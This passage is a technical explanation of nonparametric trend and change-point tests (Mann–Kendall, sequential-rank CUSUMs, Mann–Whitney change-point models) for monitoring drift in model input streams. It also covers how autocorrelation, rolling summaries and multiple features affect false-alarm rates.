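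Ties reduce the variance of the Mann–Kendall statistic. Pohlert's *Non-Parametric Trend Tests and Change-Point Detection*, the documentation of an R package, gives a variance formula that corrects for them by subtracting t(t − 1)(2t + 5) from the numerator for each group of t equal values. Features such as counts or error codes can have so many ties that the correction is large.

The ordinary CUSUM did raise an alarm on these readings, and a planned test of their mean would have found strong evidence of a shift. Both methods use the reference mean of zero, whereas Mann–Kendall compares the readings only with one another, so adding 100 to all eight would leave S at 14. If a stream shifts before the first reading in the sample and then stays level, there is no trend for the test to detect. Mann–Kendall does distinguish a rise from a fall, which the upper CUSUM cannot do when all the readings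 are above normal. Reversing the order of the eight readings changes S to −14.

### Repeating the test as readings arrive

One way to follow a stream is to recalculate the test on all the readings so far. A version named after the climatologist Raymond Sneyers counts the earlier readings that are lower than each reading, then adds up these counts over the first k readings. *Air Temperature Change in the Southern Tarim River Basin, China, 1964–2011* gives the total's mean as k(k − 1)/4 and its variance as k(k − 1)(2k + 5)/72 when nothing has changed. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the forward series, which equals S/√Var(S) without the continuity correction. From the second reading to the eighth, its values are −1.00, 0.52, 0.68, 1.47, 0.94, 1.65 and 1.73.

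Some published formulas for this test are wrong. *Impacts of climate and human activities on Daihai Lake* gives the mean as k(k + 1)/4. Anyone who used that formula would get 0.74 for the eighth value instead of 1.73.

The analyst then makes a backward series by reversing the whole record, repeating the calculation and changing the signs. The point where the two curves cross is an estimate of when the trend began. For the eight readings, they cross between the third and the fourth.

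A crossing is weak evidence of a change, because the two curves must cross unless the forward series ends at zero. The backward series starts at the forward series' final value and ends near zero, where the forward series began. *Statistical testing and spatio-temporal evolution characteristics of the coupling coordination*, a study of Chinese agriculture, treats any crossing between −1.96 and 1.96 as a statistically significant change point. By that rule, the eight readings contain a significant change, although the test on the full sample gives a p-value of 0.11. R Documentation's *Sequential Mann-Kendall test for time series* more sensibly counts a crossing as significant only if one of the curves also exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. Neither curve does so in the eight readings, so their crossing is not significant under this rule.

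The backward series is also unsuited to live monitoring because it needs later data. Each new reading changes the whole series and can move the crossing. In the example, the curves after seven readings cross between the second and third readings, and again on either side of the sixth. The eighth reading removes those crossings and produces the single one described above. In real time, an operator has only the forward series, which repeats an ordinary test at every reading, so a fixed limit of 1.96 gives an overall false-alarm rate well above 5%.

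Old readings also come to dominate the forward series on a long stream. After 1,000 stable readings, the sample contains about half a million pairs. Ten new readings far above all the earlier ones add only 10,000 rises, which changes Z by less than 1. Most monitors therefore apply the test to a sliding window of recent readings.

### The Kats trend detector

Facebook's *Kats* (2021), an open-source Python library for time series, applies Mann–Kendall to a sliding window. Its trend detector, designed for daily data, first smooths the stream by adding 20% of the newest reading to 80% of the previous smoothed value. The detector then tests the last 20 smoothed values, moves the window forward by one and repeats.

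The Mann–Kendall detector in Facebook's Kats library has a default significance level, alpha, of 0.05 and a default tau threshold of 0.8, according to the documentation page *kats.detectors.trend_mk module*. With these settings, it reports a trend only if the test is significant and tau is above 0.8 or below −0.8. It dates the change to the last day of the window, so the trend itself will have begun earlier.

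With 20 independent values there are 190 pairs, and the standard deviation of S is 30.8 when there is no trend. The 5% test requires S to be at least 62, which corresponds to a tau of 0.33. The default tau threshold of 0.8 requires S to be at least 152, which gives a Z of 4.9 and would occur by chance in about one in a million windows. The tau threshold therefore decides every alarm at the default settings. The documentation suggests setting it to zero for users who want the p-value alone to decide. But Facebook's source code stores the user's chosen significance level without passing it to the test, so the level stays at 5% even if the user sets it to 0.1%.

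Suppose that the stream takes a large, permanent step up midway through a window of 20 unsmoothed, independent values. All 100 pairs with one value from each half rise. The 90 pairs within the halves are as likely to fall as to rise, so they cancel out on average. The expected S is therefore 100, which gives a Z of about 3.2 and a tau of about 0.53. The result is significant, with a p-value near 0.001, but tau is well below the default threshold of 0.8. A larger step would not raise the expected tau, because all 100 pairs already rise.

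The step is also easiest to detect when it is at the midpoint of the window. When m of the window's 20 values come from after the step, m(20 − m) pairs span it. The expected S exceeds 62 once four new values have arrived and drops below 62 after the sixteenth. Once the new level fills the window, the expected S is zero, and the stream looks normal even though it has not returned to its old level. A monitor of this kind should therefore keep a record of its alarms.

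Smoothing changes this calculation because, after a very large step, the smoothed values climb towards the new level over many days, so pairs within the later part of the window rise too. Once 11 of the 20 values come from the climb, the expected tau is 0.81, just above the alarm threshold of 0.8. Smoothing also removes much of the random variation that obscures a slow trend. Without smoothing, the readings would have to rise by about 0.43 standard deviations a day, or about 8 standard deviations over the window, for the expected tau to reach 0.8. A total rise of about 1.7 standard deviations would be enough for the 5% test. The 0.8 threshold therefore makes more sense for smoothed data than for raw readings.

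The detector's documentation requires data without serial correlation, but the smoothed values are autocorrelated, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to them. Successive windows also share 19 of their 20 values. An operator can't calculate the ARL from alpha or tau and has to measure it by running the whole procedure, including the smoothing, on reference data.

### CUSUM on sequential ranks

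Ranking all the readings again whenever a new one arrives takes more computation as the stream grows. *The Sequential Normal Scores Transformation* (2017) notes that some monitors test only at intervals to save work, which makes them less sensitive. A sequential rank avoids the problem because later readings never change it. It is the rank of a reading among those that have arrived so far, including itself. For the eight readings, the sequential ranks are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 3, 7 and 6.

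While the stream is unchanged and its readings are independent, the ith sequential rank is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to i, and it is independent of the earlier ranks. This is true of every continuous distribution, so the analyst can treat the ranks as data with a known distribution. D. R. McDonald built a CUSUM on them in 1990. A later version comes from van Zyl and Lombard (2018), in *Sequential Rank CUSUMs for Location and Dispersion*, who convert each rank rᵢ to a score with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

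ξᵢ = (rᵢ − (i + 1)/2)/√((i² − 1)/12)

The numerator is half the reading's contribution to Mann–Kendall's S. S is the sum of these contributions, while the CUSUM scales each one, subtracts a reference value k, and resets its running total to zero whenever it would go negative.

The same table of thresholds works for any stream of independent, continuous readings. Van Zyl and Lombard calculated their table by simulating uniform random numbers. With k = 0.5, a threshold of 4.74 gives a one-sided ARL of 1,000. The operator needs no reference data, which avoids the errors in estimated baselines that make an ordinary CUSUM's false-alarm rate unpredictable.

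However, the sequential-rank CUSUM is slow to detect a change that comes early. On the eight readings, it ends at only 1.9, because it has just two readings from before the apparent shift and does not use the fact that zero is normal. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (Lombard and van Zyl, 2017) describes a related method that does use a known normal level. It assumes that normal readings are distributed symmetrically around a known median, ranks each reading by its distance from that median, and attaches a plus or minus sign to show which side the reading is on. The next table compares the three sums, all with k = 0.5.

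| Reading | x | Ordinary CUSUM | Sequential-rank CUSUM | Signed-rank CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The signed-rank CUSUM nearly raises an alarm at a one-sided ARL of 1,000, where its threshold is also 4.74. At an ARL of 500, the threshold is 4.13 and the eighth reading raises the alarm. Most of the gap between the ordinary CUSUM and the unsigned CUSUM therefore comes from knowing the normal level, and only a little comes from using actual values instead of ranks.

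The signed-rank CUSUM assumes a symmetric distribution, which limits its use because many input features, such as prompt lengths and incomes, have a long tail on one side. In a simulation by Lombard and van Zyl, the stream changed from a normal distribution to a heavily skewed one with the same mean and variance. A signed-rank CUSUM designed to average 500 readings between false alarms then raised an alarm after about 80 to 100 readings. If a feature is skewed from the start, false alarms will occur about that often.

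The unsigned version works with skewed data, but its response to a lasting shift fades because each new reading is ranked against a mixture of readings from before and after the shift, and the share from before keeps falling. Van Zyl and Lombard show that after τ normal readings, a small shift of δ standard deviations initially raises the average score by about δ. After m more readings, the increase has shrunk to about δτ/(τ + m). If the shift comes after 50 readings, the increase has halved by the hundredth reading.

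As a result, the sum may never reach its threshold except by chance. For example, with a reference value of 0.25 and a threshold of 8.52, which together give a two-sided ARL of 500, a shift of half a standard deviation after 50 readings keeps the average score above the reference value for only about 48 readings. In that time the sum gains about 4.5, roughly half the threshold. The same shift after 250 normal readings would add about 22. Van Zyl and Lombard therefore advise operators to act quickly on an alarm, before the evidence fades.

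### Searching for a step with the Mann–Whitney test

For a step change, comparing readings from before the step with readings from after it is more efficient than comparing all pairs. The Mann–Whitney test does this for a given split of the data by counting the pairs in which the later reading is higher. In the example of a large step midway through 20 values, it uses the 100 informative pairs and omits the 90 that add noise, giving a standardised statistic of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for Mann–Kendall. For 20 values that rise steadily, Mann–Kendall gives 6.1, compared with 3.8 for Mann–Whitney at the best split.

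On a live stream, nobody knows where to split the data, so a chart proposed by Douglas Hawkins and Qiqi Deng in 2010 tries every split each time a reading arrives. *Non-Parametric Time Between Events and Amplitude Methods for Monitoring Drought Characteristics* (2025) describes this chart among methods for monitoring droughts. Gordon Ross, Dimitris Tasoulis and Niall Adams extended this family of methods, known as change-point models, in 2011. *Parametric and Nonparametric Sequential Change Detection in R* (Ross, 2015) explains the procedure and provides software for it.

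For each split, the monitor standardises the Mann–Whitney count by subtracting its no-change mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then compares the largest absolute value over all splits with a threshold. For the eight readings, the largest value is 2.0, for the split after the second reading, since all six later readings are higher than both earlier ones. This is the most extreme result possible for a two-against-six split, but it has a 1 in 28 chance of occurring at that split even if nothing has changed. In Ross's examples, testing starts only after 20 readings, because the tests have little power on smaller samples.

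Because the test is repeated, Ross simulates a separate threshold for each sample size, chosen so that the chance of a false alarm at the next reading, given none so far, is always the same small number α. The ARL is then exactly 1/α. As with sequential ranks, the thresholds are the same for any continuous distribution. The software includes tables for ARLs from 370 to 50,000.

When the monitor raises an alarm, it takes the split with the largest test statistic as its estimate of the change point, discards the readings before that point and restarts. Ross demonstrates this on 150 heavy-tailed readings that step up by 3 after the 50th and back down after the 100th. The monitor detected the changes at readings 53 and 105 and placed the change points at 49 and 100. Restarting makes the new level the baseline, which suits a stream with several legitimate changes but would be wrong if the first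 alarm came from a fault that nobody had repaired.

Older rank tests for a step change, such as Pettitt's, also compare the data before and after every possible split, but they are designed for a complete record. Zhou, van Nooijen and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative analysis of nonparametric change-point detectors commonly used in hydrology*, tested Pettitt's method and two others and found low detection rates for changes near either end of a series. This is a problem for monitoring, because a new change is always near the end of the data.

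Van Zyl and Lombard compared their sequential-rank CUSUM with the Hawkins–Deng chart on simulated normal data, with a two-sided ARL of 500 for both. The table gives the average detection delay.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Normal readings before it | Rank CUSUM, k = 0.25 | Rank CUSUM, k = 0.5 | Mann–Whitney model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 133 | 253 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 36 | 63 | 38 |
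| 1 | 50 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| 1 | 250 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The amount of normal data before the shift matters far more than the choice between the two methods. With 250 normal readings, both detect a shift of one standard deviation almost as quickly as an ordinary CUSUM with a known baseline, which takes about 10 readings at a similar false-alarm rate. The rank CUSUM takes less computation, but its delay depends on the reference value k, which the half-shift rule sets too high here because the evidence of a shift fades. The Mann–Whitney model has no reference value to choose.

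### What ranks gain and lose

If the last of the eight readings had been 2.2 instead of 1.5, it would have been the highest so far, S would have been 18, and the Mann–Kendall test would have been significant (p ≈ 0.04). A value of 2,200 would have given the same result, because the test uses only the ranks of the readings. This limits the effect of a corrupted reading, but it also means that the test can't distinguish a catastrophic failure from a slight increase.

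Lang and Zoubir, in *A Nonparametric Cumulative Sum Scheme Based on Sequential Ranks*, measured the benefit by contaminating normal data, drawing a fifth of the readings from a much wider distribution with the same mean. The ordinary CUSUM's ARL fell from 196 to 12, which would make it useless in practice. The ARL of McDonald's rank CUSUM fell only from 269 to 243. Lombard and van Zyl give a real example from two laboratories that measured the ash content of the same coal samples. The signed-rank CUSUM raised no alarm when a spreadsheet error produced a difference of 3.81 between the laboratories, about six standard deviations from zero. It raised one at the 235th sample for a lasting shift that it dated to the 214th.

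Rank methods can detect a shift faster when the data have heavy tails. In van Zyl and Lombard's comparison, the readings shifted by half a standard deviation after the first 50. The rank CUSUM with k = 0.25 took 133 readings to detect the shift in normally distributed data, but 47 in heavy-tailed data with the same standard deviation. Rare extreme values account for much of the standard deviation in heavy-tailed data, and most readings lie close together, so a shift of that size changes many ranks.

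A sum of standardised ranks has a minimum detection delay, even for very large shifts, because each reading can add at most √3 (about 1.73) before k is subtracted. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4.74, a sum starting from zero needs at least four readings to raise an alarm. Running Shewhart's rule alongside can catch these shifts sooner, provided its limits are wide enough to ignore routine outliers.

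The Mann–Whitney model and the sequential-rank CUSUM described here test for changes in level, while other rank statistics test for changes in spread. Ross simulated a normal stream whose standard deviation doubled after 50 readings. A change-point model using Mood's rank test took an average of 18 readings to detect the change, compared with 16 for one using Bartlett's test, which assumes normal data. These averages come from only 100 runs each, so the difference is within the simulation's error.

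Rank methods are most useful before an operator has any reference data, but they are slow to detect early changes. In Lang and Zoubir's uncontaminated simulation, the mean rose by one standard deviation at the 20th reading. McDonald's CUSUM took 30 readings to detect the change, compared with 6 for the ordinary CUSUM. Lang and Zoubir cut the delay to 15 by making the threshold depend on how long ago the sum was last zero. A CUSUM on the actual readings, with thresholds bootstrapped from 1,000 training readings, took 7 readings and kept its false-alarm rate under contamination. They therefore recommend the rank version during start-up, while the operator collects enough data to set up the bootstrapped one.

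## What serial dependence does to both tests

The run lengths and p-values given so far for CUSUM and Mann–Kendall assume independent readings. Readings from a live service usually resemble the ones just before them, so ordinary runs of high or low readings last longer than they would in independent data. Both tests then raise more false alarms than their settings are meant to allow.

### Why input streams are dependent

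Autocorrelation is correlation between values of the same stream at different times. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that it appears when readings arrive faster than a system recovers from a disturbance, so several readings in a row contain it. For example, a news story that dominates a chatbot's prompts for six hours affects six hourly readings. Sampling more often strengthens the correlation between consecutive readings. If readings an hour apart have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation decays exponentially with time, readings ten minutes apart have a correlation of 0.89.

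Input streams also follow daily, weekly and yearly cycles. Suppose a weekly cycle raises hourly readings one standard deviation above the overall mean at its peak and lowers them by the same amount at its trough. That cycle alone would take a CUSUM with k = 0.5 to about 18 every week, above the usual threshold of 5. A Mann–Kendall test on the rising half of the cycle would find a strong upward trend.

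The operator expects such a cycle, so it should not count as drift, even though the distribution changes from hour to hour. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that drift in a single dependent stream is better defined as unexpected change, meaning change that requires retraining a model of the stream. One of their examples is a stream that starts at 1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random time. Across many such streams, the two values are equally common at every moment, so the distribution never changes. But an operator sees only one stream, and it has an obvious jump.

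Hinder and colleagues also simulated noisy repeating curves and shifted the pattern in time halfway through, as might happen if a server's clock changed. None of the five existing methods they tried detected the shift. Their own method did, by fitting a repeating curve to the whole stream and checking whether the smoothed errors still contained a pattern. The artificial curves suited a method built on periodic functions, so real traffic would be a harder test.

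### How correlation inflates sums and ranks

The simplest model of autocorrelation is the first-order autoregressive stream, or AR(1):

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here ε is independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbouring readings. Readings i steps apart have a correlation of φⁱ.

The variance of a sum of n independent readings is n times the variance of one. With correlated readings, every pair adds its covariance as well, which multiplies the variance of the sum by

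1 + (2/n)[(n − 1)φ + (n − 2)φ² + … + φⁿ⁻¹]

For long samples this factor approaches (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The variance of Mann–Kendall's S grows by nearly the same factor, because S depends on ranks, which are almost as strongly correlated as the readings. The table shows how this affects a two-sided test at the 5% level on a long stream in which nothing has changed.

| φ | Variance compared with independent readings | Actual false-positive rate |
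|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 65% |

Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect and makes both tests too cautious.

If the eight readings used earlier are independent, their mean is 2.8 standard errors above zero. If φ = 0.5, the variance of their sum is 2.5 times as large, so the mean is only 1.8 standard errors above zero and is no longer significant at the 5% level. We can't tell from the readings which figure is right, because their sample autocorrelation of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.35 and is therefore consistent with both φ = 0 and φ = 0.5.

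In *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*, Tyagi and Yadav (2021) simulate a variant that applies CUSUM to a weighted average of current and past readings. Their simulated streams consist of an AR(1) component plus independent noise. At one threshold, the average run length (ARL) without a shift was 631 for independent readings and 72 for the most strongly correlated stream, whose neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.72. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rose only from 11 readings to 14.

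How much serial dependence shortens the ARL depends on the correlations at all lags, not just the correlation between neighbouring readings. Tyagi and Yadav found an ARL of 247 for a stream in which the correlation between neighbours was only 0.08 but faded slowly at longer lags, and 237 for one in which it was 0.20 but faded quickly. The ARLs are similar because the correlations add up to similar totals over all lags, 0.40 and 0.33. An operator who checks only neighbouring readings could therefore dismiss a weak but persistent correlation that more than halves the ARL.

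Kulkarni and von Storch (1995), in *Monte Carlo experiments on the effect of serial correlation*, showed by simulation that even moderate autocorrelation makes the Mann–Kendall test produce too many false trends. Collaud Coen, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the prewhitening method, the time granularity, and the time segmentation*, applied the test to the number of aerosol particles in the air at a station in Illinois, using 40 combinations of record length and averaging period. The uncorrected test found a significant trend in 35 of them, and 27 remained after a standard correction for autocorrelation. Some of the eight lost trends may have been real, because the true trend is unknown.

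### Averaging and seasonal adjustment

Averaging readings over longer periods reduces autocorrelation, but it delays detection and may not reduce autocorrelation enough. If daily readings follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.8, neighbouring monthly averages have a correlation of only 0.09. But in five of the seven atmospheric series that Collaud Coen and colleagues studied, averaging over periods of up to a month lowered the correlation between neighbouring values by less than 0.2. All seven series had yearly cycles, which monthly averages preserve.

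Cycles require a separate adjustment. For CUSUM, the operator can subtract a separate baseline for each hour of the week. This takes a lot of reference data, because eight weeks of data provide only eight readings for each of the 168 hours. The typical error in each baseline is then about a third of a standard deviation. Pooling similar hours or fitting a smooth curve reduces the error if the true pattern is smooth.

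The seasonal Mann–Kendall test compares readings only with others from the same part of the cycle, such as one Monday morning with another, and then adds up the separate values of S. This discards most of the comparisons, since only 168 of the 56,280 pairs in two weeks of hourly readings share the same hour of the week. The combined result is also hard to interpret if weekday readings rise while weekend readings fall, because the two trends can cancel out.

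Seasonal adjustment removes a predictable pattern but leaves any correlation between deviations from it. For example, an unusually busy Monday morning may still be followed by an unusually busy afternoon.

### Prewhitening and the change it removes

Prewhitening, which Kulkarni and von Storch proposed for the Mann–Kendall test, subtracts the predictable part of each reading before testing. The analyst estimates the correlation r between neighbouring readings and replaces each xₜ with xₜ − r·xₜ₋₁. If the stream is AR(1) and r is accurate, the new values are independent. More elaborate forecasting models can replace this prediction.

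The subtraction also shrinks any real change. Larsen and colleagues show that the first prewhitened reading after a step contains the whole step, but each later one contains a fraction 1 − φ of it, because the previous reading also contains the step. With φ = 0.8, a fifth of the step remains in those later readings. The slope of a steady trend shrinks by the same factor.

Some of this loss occurs because correlated readings contain less information than independent ones. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the mean rises by one standard deviation. The lasting shift in the prewhitened readings is 0.5, and their noise has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the shift is 0.58 standard deviations. An optimal detector would need about three times as many readings as for the same shift in independent data, whether it used the raw stream or the prewhitened one.

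The avoidable loss comes from estimating r on data that already contain the change. If independent readings step up by two standard deviations halfway through a sample, neighbouring readings tend to be high together or low together, so the estimated correlation is about 0.5 even though the true one is zero. Prewhitening with r = 0.5 then reduces the step to about 0.9 standard deviations of the prewhitened noise. Hydrologists often face this problem because they have only one record. A model's operator can estimate r from reference data instead, although the correlation may also change later.

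A popular alternative, trend-free prewhitening, is meant to protect the trend. The analyst estimates the slope, subtracts it, prewhitens the remainder and adds the slope back. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *The importance of prewhitening in change point analysis under persistence*, show that this fails because autocorrelated noise often produces an apparent slope, which the procedure restores at full size after shrinking the noise around it. In their simulations without a trend, the method was completely ineffective at controlling false positives. Dividing the prewhitened noise by 1 − r before adding the slope back largely solved the problem.

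Serinaldi and Kilsby also found that autocorrelation affects Pettitt's test for a step even more than Mann–Kendall. Their best remedy for Pettitt's test estimates the step and the correlation together, then corrects the correlation estimate, which tends to be too low in small samples. Its success depended strongly on choosing the right model of the dependence. If a stream's correlation fades more slowly than an AR(1) model allows, the stream will still be autocorrelated after this kind of prewhitening.

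### Correcting the variance of S

The Hamed–Rao and Yue–Wang corrections leave the readings alone and enlarge the variance of S instead. Both first remove an estimated linear trend so that it does not inflate the estimated correlation. The Yue–Wang version then applies the formula for the variance of a sum, usually with only the correlation between neighbours. The Hamed–Rao version uses the correlations between ranks, keeps only those that are statistically significant, and multiplies the variance by

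1 + 2/[n(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ(n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2)rᵢ

where rᵢ is the correlation between ranks i steps apart and the sum runs over the lags kept.

For the eight readings, S was 14, with a standard deviation of 8.08. If the rank correlations were 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the analyst kept them all, the formula would multiply the variance by 1.86. This would raise the standard deviation to 11.0, lower Z from 1.61 to 1.18, and raise the p-value from 0.11 to 0.24.

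These corrections depend on a good estimate of the correlation. With 100 readings and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09. An estimate one standard error too low gives a variance factor of 2.4 instead of 3, and an estimate one standard error too high gives 3.8.

Both corrections also assume that S follows a normal distribution once its variance is right. Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2025), in *On the Gaussian distribution of the Mann-Kendall tau*, show that this assumption can be badly wrong for short autocorrelated series. Sampling the same stretch of time more and more finely adds readings but also increases the correlation between neighbours, and the spread of Kendall's tau does not shrink to zero. Since tau must lie between −1 and 1, its distribution then covers only a few standard deviations and cannot become normal. When the correlation is very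 strong, the distribution has two peaks, because a slowly wandering stream usually rises or falls over most of a short window.

They suggest calculating φⁿ⁻¹, the correlation between the first and last readings, and advise against the normal approximation if it exceeds 10⁻⁸. For 20 readings with φ = 0.5, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the corrected tests are unsuitable. By this rule, a stream with φ = 0.5 needs at least 28 readings, and one with φ = 0.8 needs 84. Kats, the Facebook library described earlier, fails this check. Its smoothing gives even independent readings a φ of 0.8, and its window holds only 20 readings, so φⁿ⁻¹ is 0.014.

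The cut-off marks roughly where a standard normality test, applied to 100 simulated values of tau, starts to reject too often. It does not measure how wrong a particular p-value will be. The problem also occurs outside extreme cases. Gamot and colleagues checked 14 river-flow series from the papers that introduced corrected tests, and seven failed.

### Trends in rolling summaries

Many monitors test a rolling summary, such as a seven-day average of a classifier's confidence, instead of the raw readings. Neighbouring summaries share most of their data, so they are autocorrelated even if the raw readings are independent.

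In *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions* (2026), Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren measured the effect on forecasts of critical transitions, which are abrupt shifts in systems such as climates or ecosystems. As a transition approaches, the system recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its variance and autocorrelation tend to rise. Researchers calculate these quantities in overlapping windows and use Mann–Kendall to look for a trend. Gamot et al. kept their simulated system at a fixed distance from any transition, so every significant trend was a false positive.

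In the main comparison, each series had 100 readings and the window moved forward one reading at a time. The original test and both corrected tests had false-positive rates well above the nominal 5%, even when the window covered only 5% of the series. The rates rose with window size and passed 50% when the window covered half the series, a size the field's guidelines recommend. The corrected tests came closer to the true distribution than the original, and Hamed–Rao came closest, but neither was reliable.

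The rates are so high because serial dependence increases the variance of S. In the simpler case of a moving average of five independent readings, the variance is almost five times its usual value, which gives the original test a false-positive rate of over a third. With a window of 50 in a series of 100, any tau beyond ±0.19 is significant under the original test, but according to the 2025 theory, the standard deviation of tau for such averages is about 0.49 when nothing has changed.

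Moving the window forward in larger steps reduced false positives, but the Hamed–Rao test still gave too many with steps of 5% of the series. At that step size, a window half as long as the series left only 11 values to test. Longer series did not solve the problem either when the window grew in proportion.

Overlap between windows should have the same effect on rolling summaries of model inputs, because the effect comes from reusing the same readings. Gamot and colleagues found that the distribution of tau depended mainly on the window's length as a share of the series, and hardly at all on the kind of transition or on whether the summary was a variance or an autocorrelation. For a seven-day rolling average tested over 60 days, that share is about 12%, well within the range where the tests failed. The exact false-positive rates may differ, since they also depend on how the simulations removed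 slow trends from the raw data and generated the noise.

Summaries that do not overlap avoid this problem. For example, eight separate weekly averages of independent readings are themselves independent. However, the series is much shorter, and new data can wait up to a week before entering the test.

### Thresholds from simulation and block resampling

An operator can also leave the stream autocorrelated and choose a threshold that allows for it. Even for an AR(1) stream, the equations for CUSUM's ARL have no analytic solution, so *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) estimates it by simulation. Larsen and colleagues also use simulation to set their detector's threshold. They run a fitted model of normal operation, measure the ARL at a trial threshold and adjust the threshold until the ARL reaches the target. Their target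 was 370.4, and they needed 21,512 simulated runs per threshold to estimate the ARL to within about five readings.

In *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009) set up the CUSUM using the sum of the covariances at all lags, which they estimate from training data without choosing a specific model. This sum captures weak but persistent correlation, but is hard to estimate from a short record.

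Block resampling makes fewer assumptions about the form of the dependence. The operator cuts the reference data into blocks of consecutive readings, draws blocks at random and joins them into long artificial streams in which nothing has changed. The operator then runs the detector on these streams to find the threshold that gives the desired ARL. Ordinary bootstrapping draws one reading at a time, which would destroy the autocorrelation. Blocks preserve it except at the joins, so they have to be much longer than the correlation lasts. A stream with a weekly cycle needs blocks of whole weeks, so a year of reference data provides at most 52 separate blocks.

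For a trend test, the operator calculates tau on each artificial stream and checks how often it is as extreme as the observed value. If the monitor uses rolling summaries, the resampling should start from the raw readings and repeat every later step, with the same overlap between windows. Gamot and colleagues recommend a similar approach using series simulated from a fitted model, which takes more computation but does not assume that tau is normally distributed.

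The threshold must be much higher on a correlated stream, whatever the method. With k = 0.5 and φ = 0.5, raising h by 1 multiplies the ARL by only about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for independent readings. By a standard approximation, h would have to rise from 5 to about 12 or 13 to restore the one-sided ARL of 931, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 25 readings instead of 10.

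## Monitoring many features with principal components

Each test described so far monitors one sequence of numbers, but a deployed model may take hundreds of features. An operator can run a separate test on each feature, but then the false alarms add up, and the tests miss changes in how the features vary together. Multivariate versions of CUSUM and Mann–Kendall combine the features in one statistic. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead replaces correlated features with uncorrelated combinations of them, which the operator can test one by one.

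### Separate tests for each feature

A two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of 465. An operator who runs one on each of 50 features, and resets each sum after its own alarm, gets on average one false alarm about every nine readings. Correlation between the features does not change this average, but it makes the false alarms cluster.

Higher thresholds solve this problem but moderately delay detection. To return the whole monitor to one false alarm per 465 readings, each feature needs an ARL of about 23,000. Each unit added to h multiplies the ARL by about 2.7, so h has to rise from 5 to about 9. This raises the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 readings to about 18. Going from 50 features to 500 would add only about five more readings to the delay.

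Missed changes in the relationship between features are harder to fix. Suppose a chatbot's operator monitors the average number of words and the average number of tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) in each hour's prompts. The operator standardises both averages, which have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference data. Some users then switch to a language that the model splits into more tokens per word, so the token average rises by half a standard deviation and the word average falls by half a standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 on either average alone takes about 29 readings to detect a shift of that size. But the difference between the two standardised averages has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or 0.45, so its shift of 1 is 2.24 standard deviations.

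### CUSUM on several features at once

John Healy showed in 1987 that if the analyst knows the size and direction of the shift, a CUSUM on many features reduces to an ordinary one. Suppose each reading x is a list of features from a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, whose mean shifts from zero to μ. The log-likelihood ratio is then

ℓ(x) = μᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ

The quantity M = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the size of the shift in standard deviations after allowing for the correlations. Dividing ℓ by M gives

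Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − M/2), with zₜ = μᵀΣ⁻¹xₜ/M

Here z is a weighted sum of the features, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that shifts from 0 to M. In the chatbot example, z is the token average minus the word average, divided by 0.45, and M is 2.24. According to SAS's run lengths, a CUSUM designed for a shift of about this size detects it in about 3 readings instead of 29.

Healy's CUSUM detects shifts quickly because it monitors only one direction. If the token and word averages rose together by the same amount, the mean of z would not change, and the monitor would raise an alarm no more often than on normal data.

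Ronald Crosier's 1988 version does not require a known direction. It accumulates the readings as a vector, S, whose length is measured by the same formula as the Mahalanobis distance. At each step, the monitor adds the new reading to S and shortens the result by k without changing its direction. If the result is shorter than k, S returns to zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the length of S reaches h. In the example, a reading exactly at the new mean has a length of 2.24, so with k = 0.5 each such reading would add 1.74. At the alarm, the direction of S indicates which features have moved and which way. But random variation in every direction adds to the length, so h must rise with the number of features.

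### Mann–Kendall on several features at once

The multivariate Mann–Kendall test that Robert Hirsch and James Slack published in 1984 calculates S for each feature and adds the results. The variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the S values plus the covariances between them, which the analyst estimates from the ranks. The test works well if the features tend to rise or fall together, but opposite trends can cancel. If one feature consists of the eight readings used earlier and another of the same readings in reverse order, their S values are 14 and −14, and the total is zero.

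In multivariate mode, Facebook's Kats library calculates a tau for each feature and an overall tau. Only the overall tau can trigger an alarm, so opposite trends in different features can go unreported even though the library records each one. If every feature has the same number of readings and no ties, the overall tau is the average of the separate ones. If one of ten such features rises at every step and the rest show no trend, the overall tau is 0.1, well below the default threshold of 0.8.

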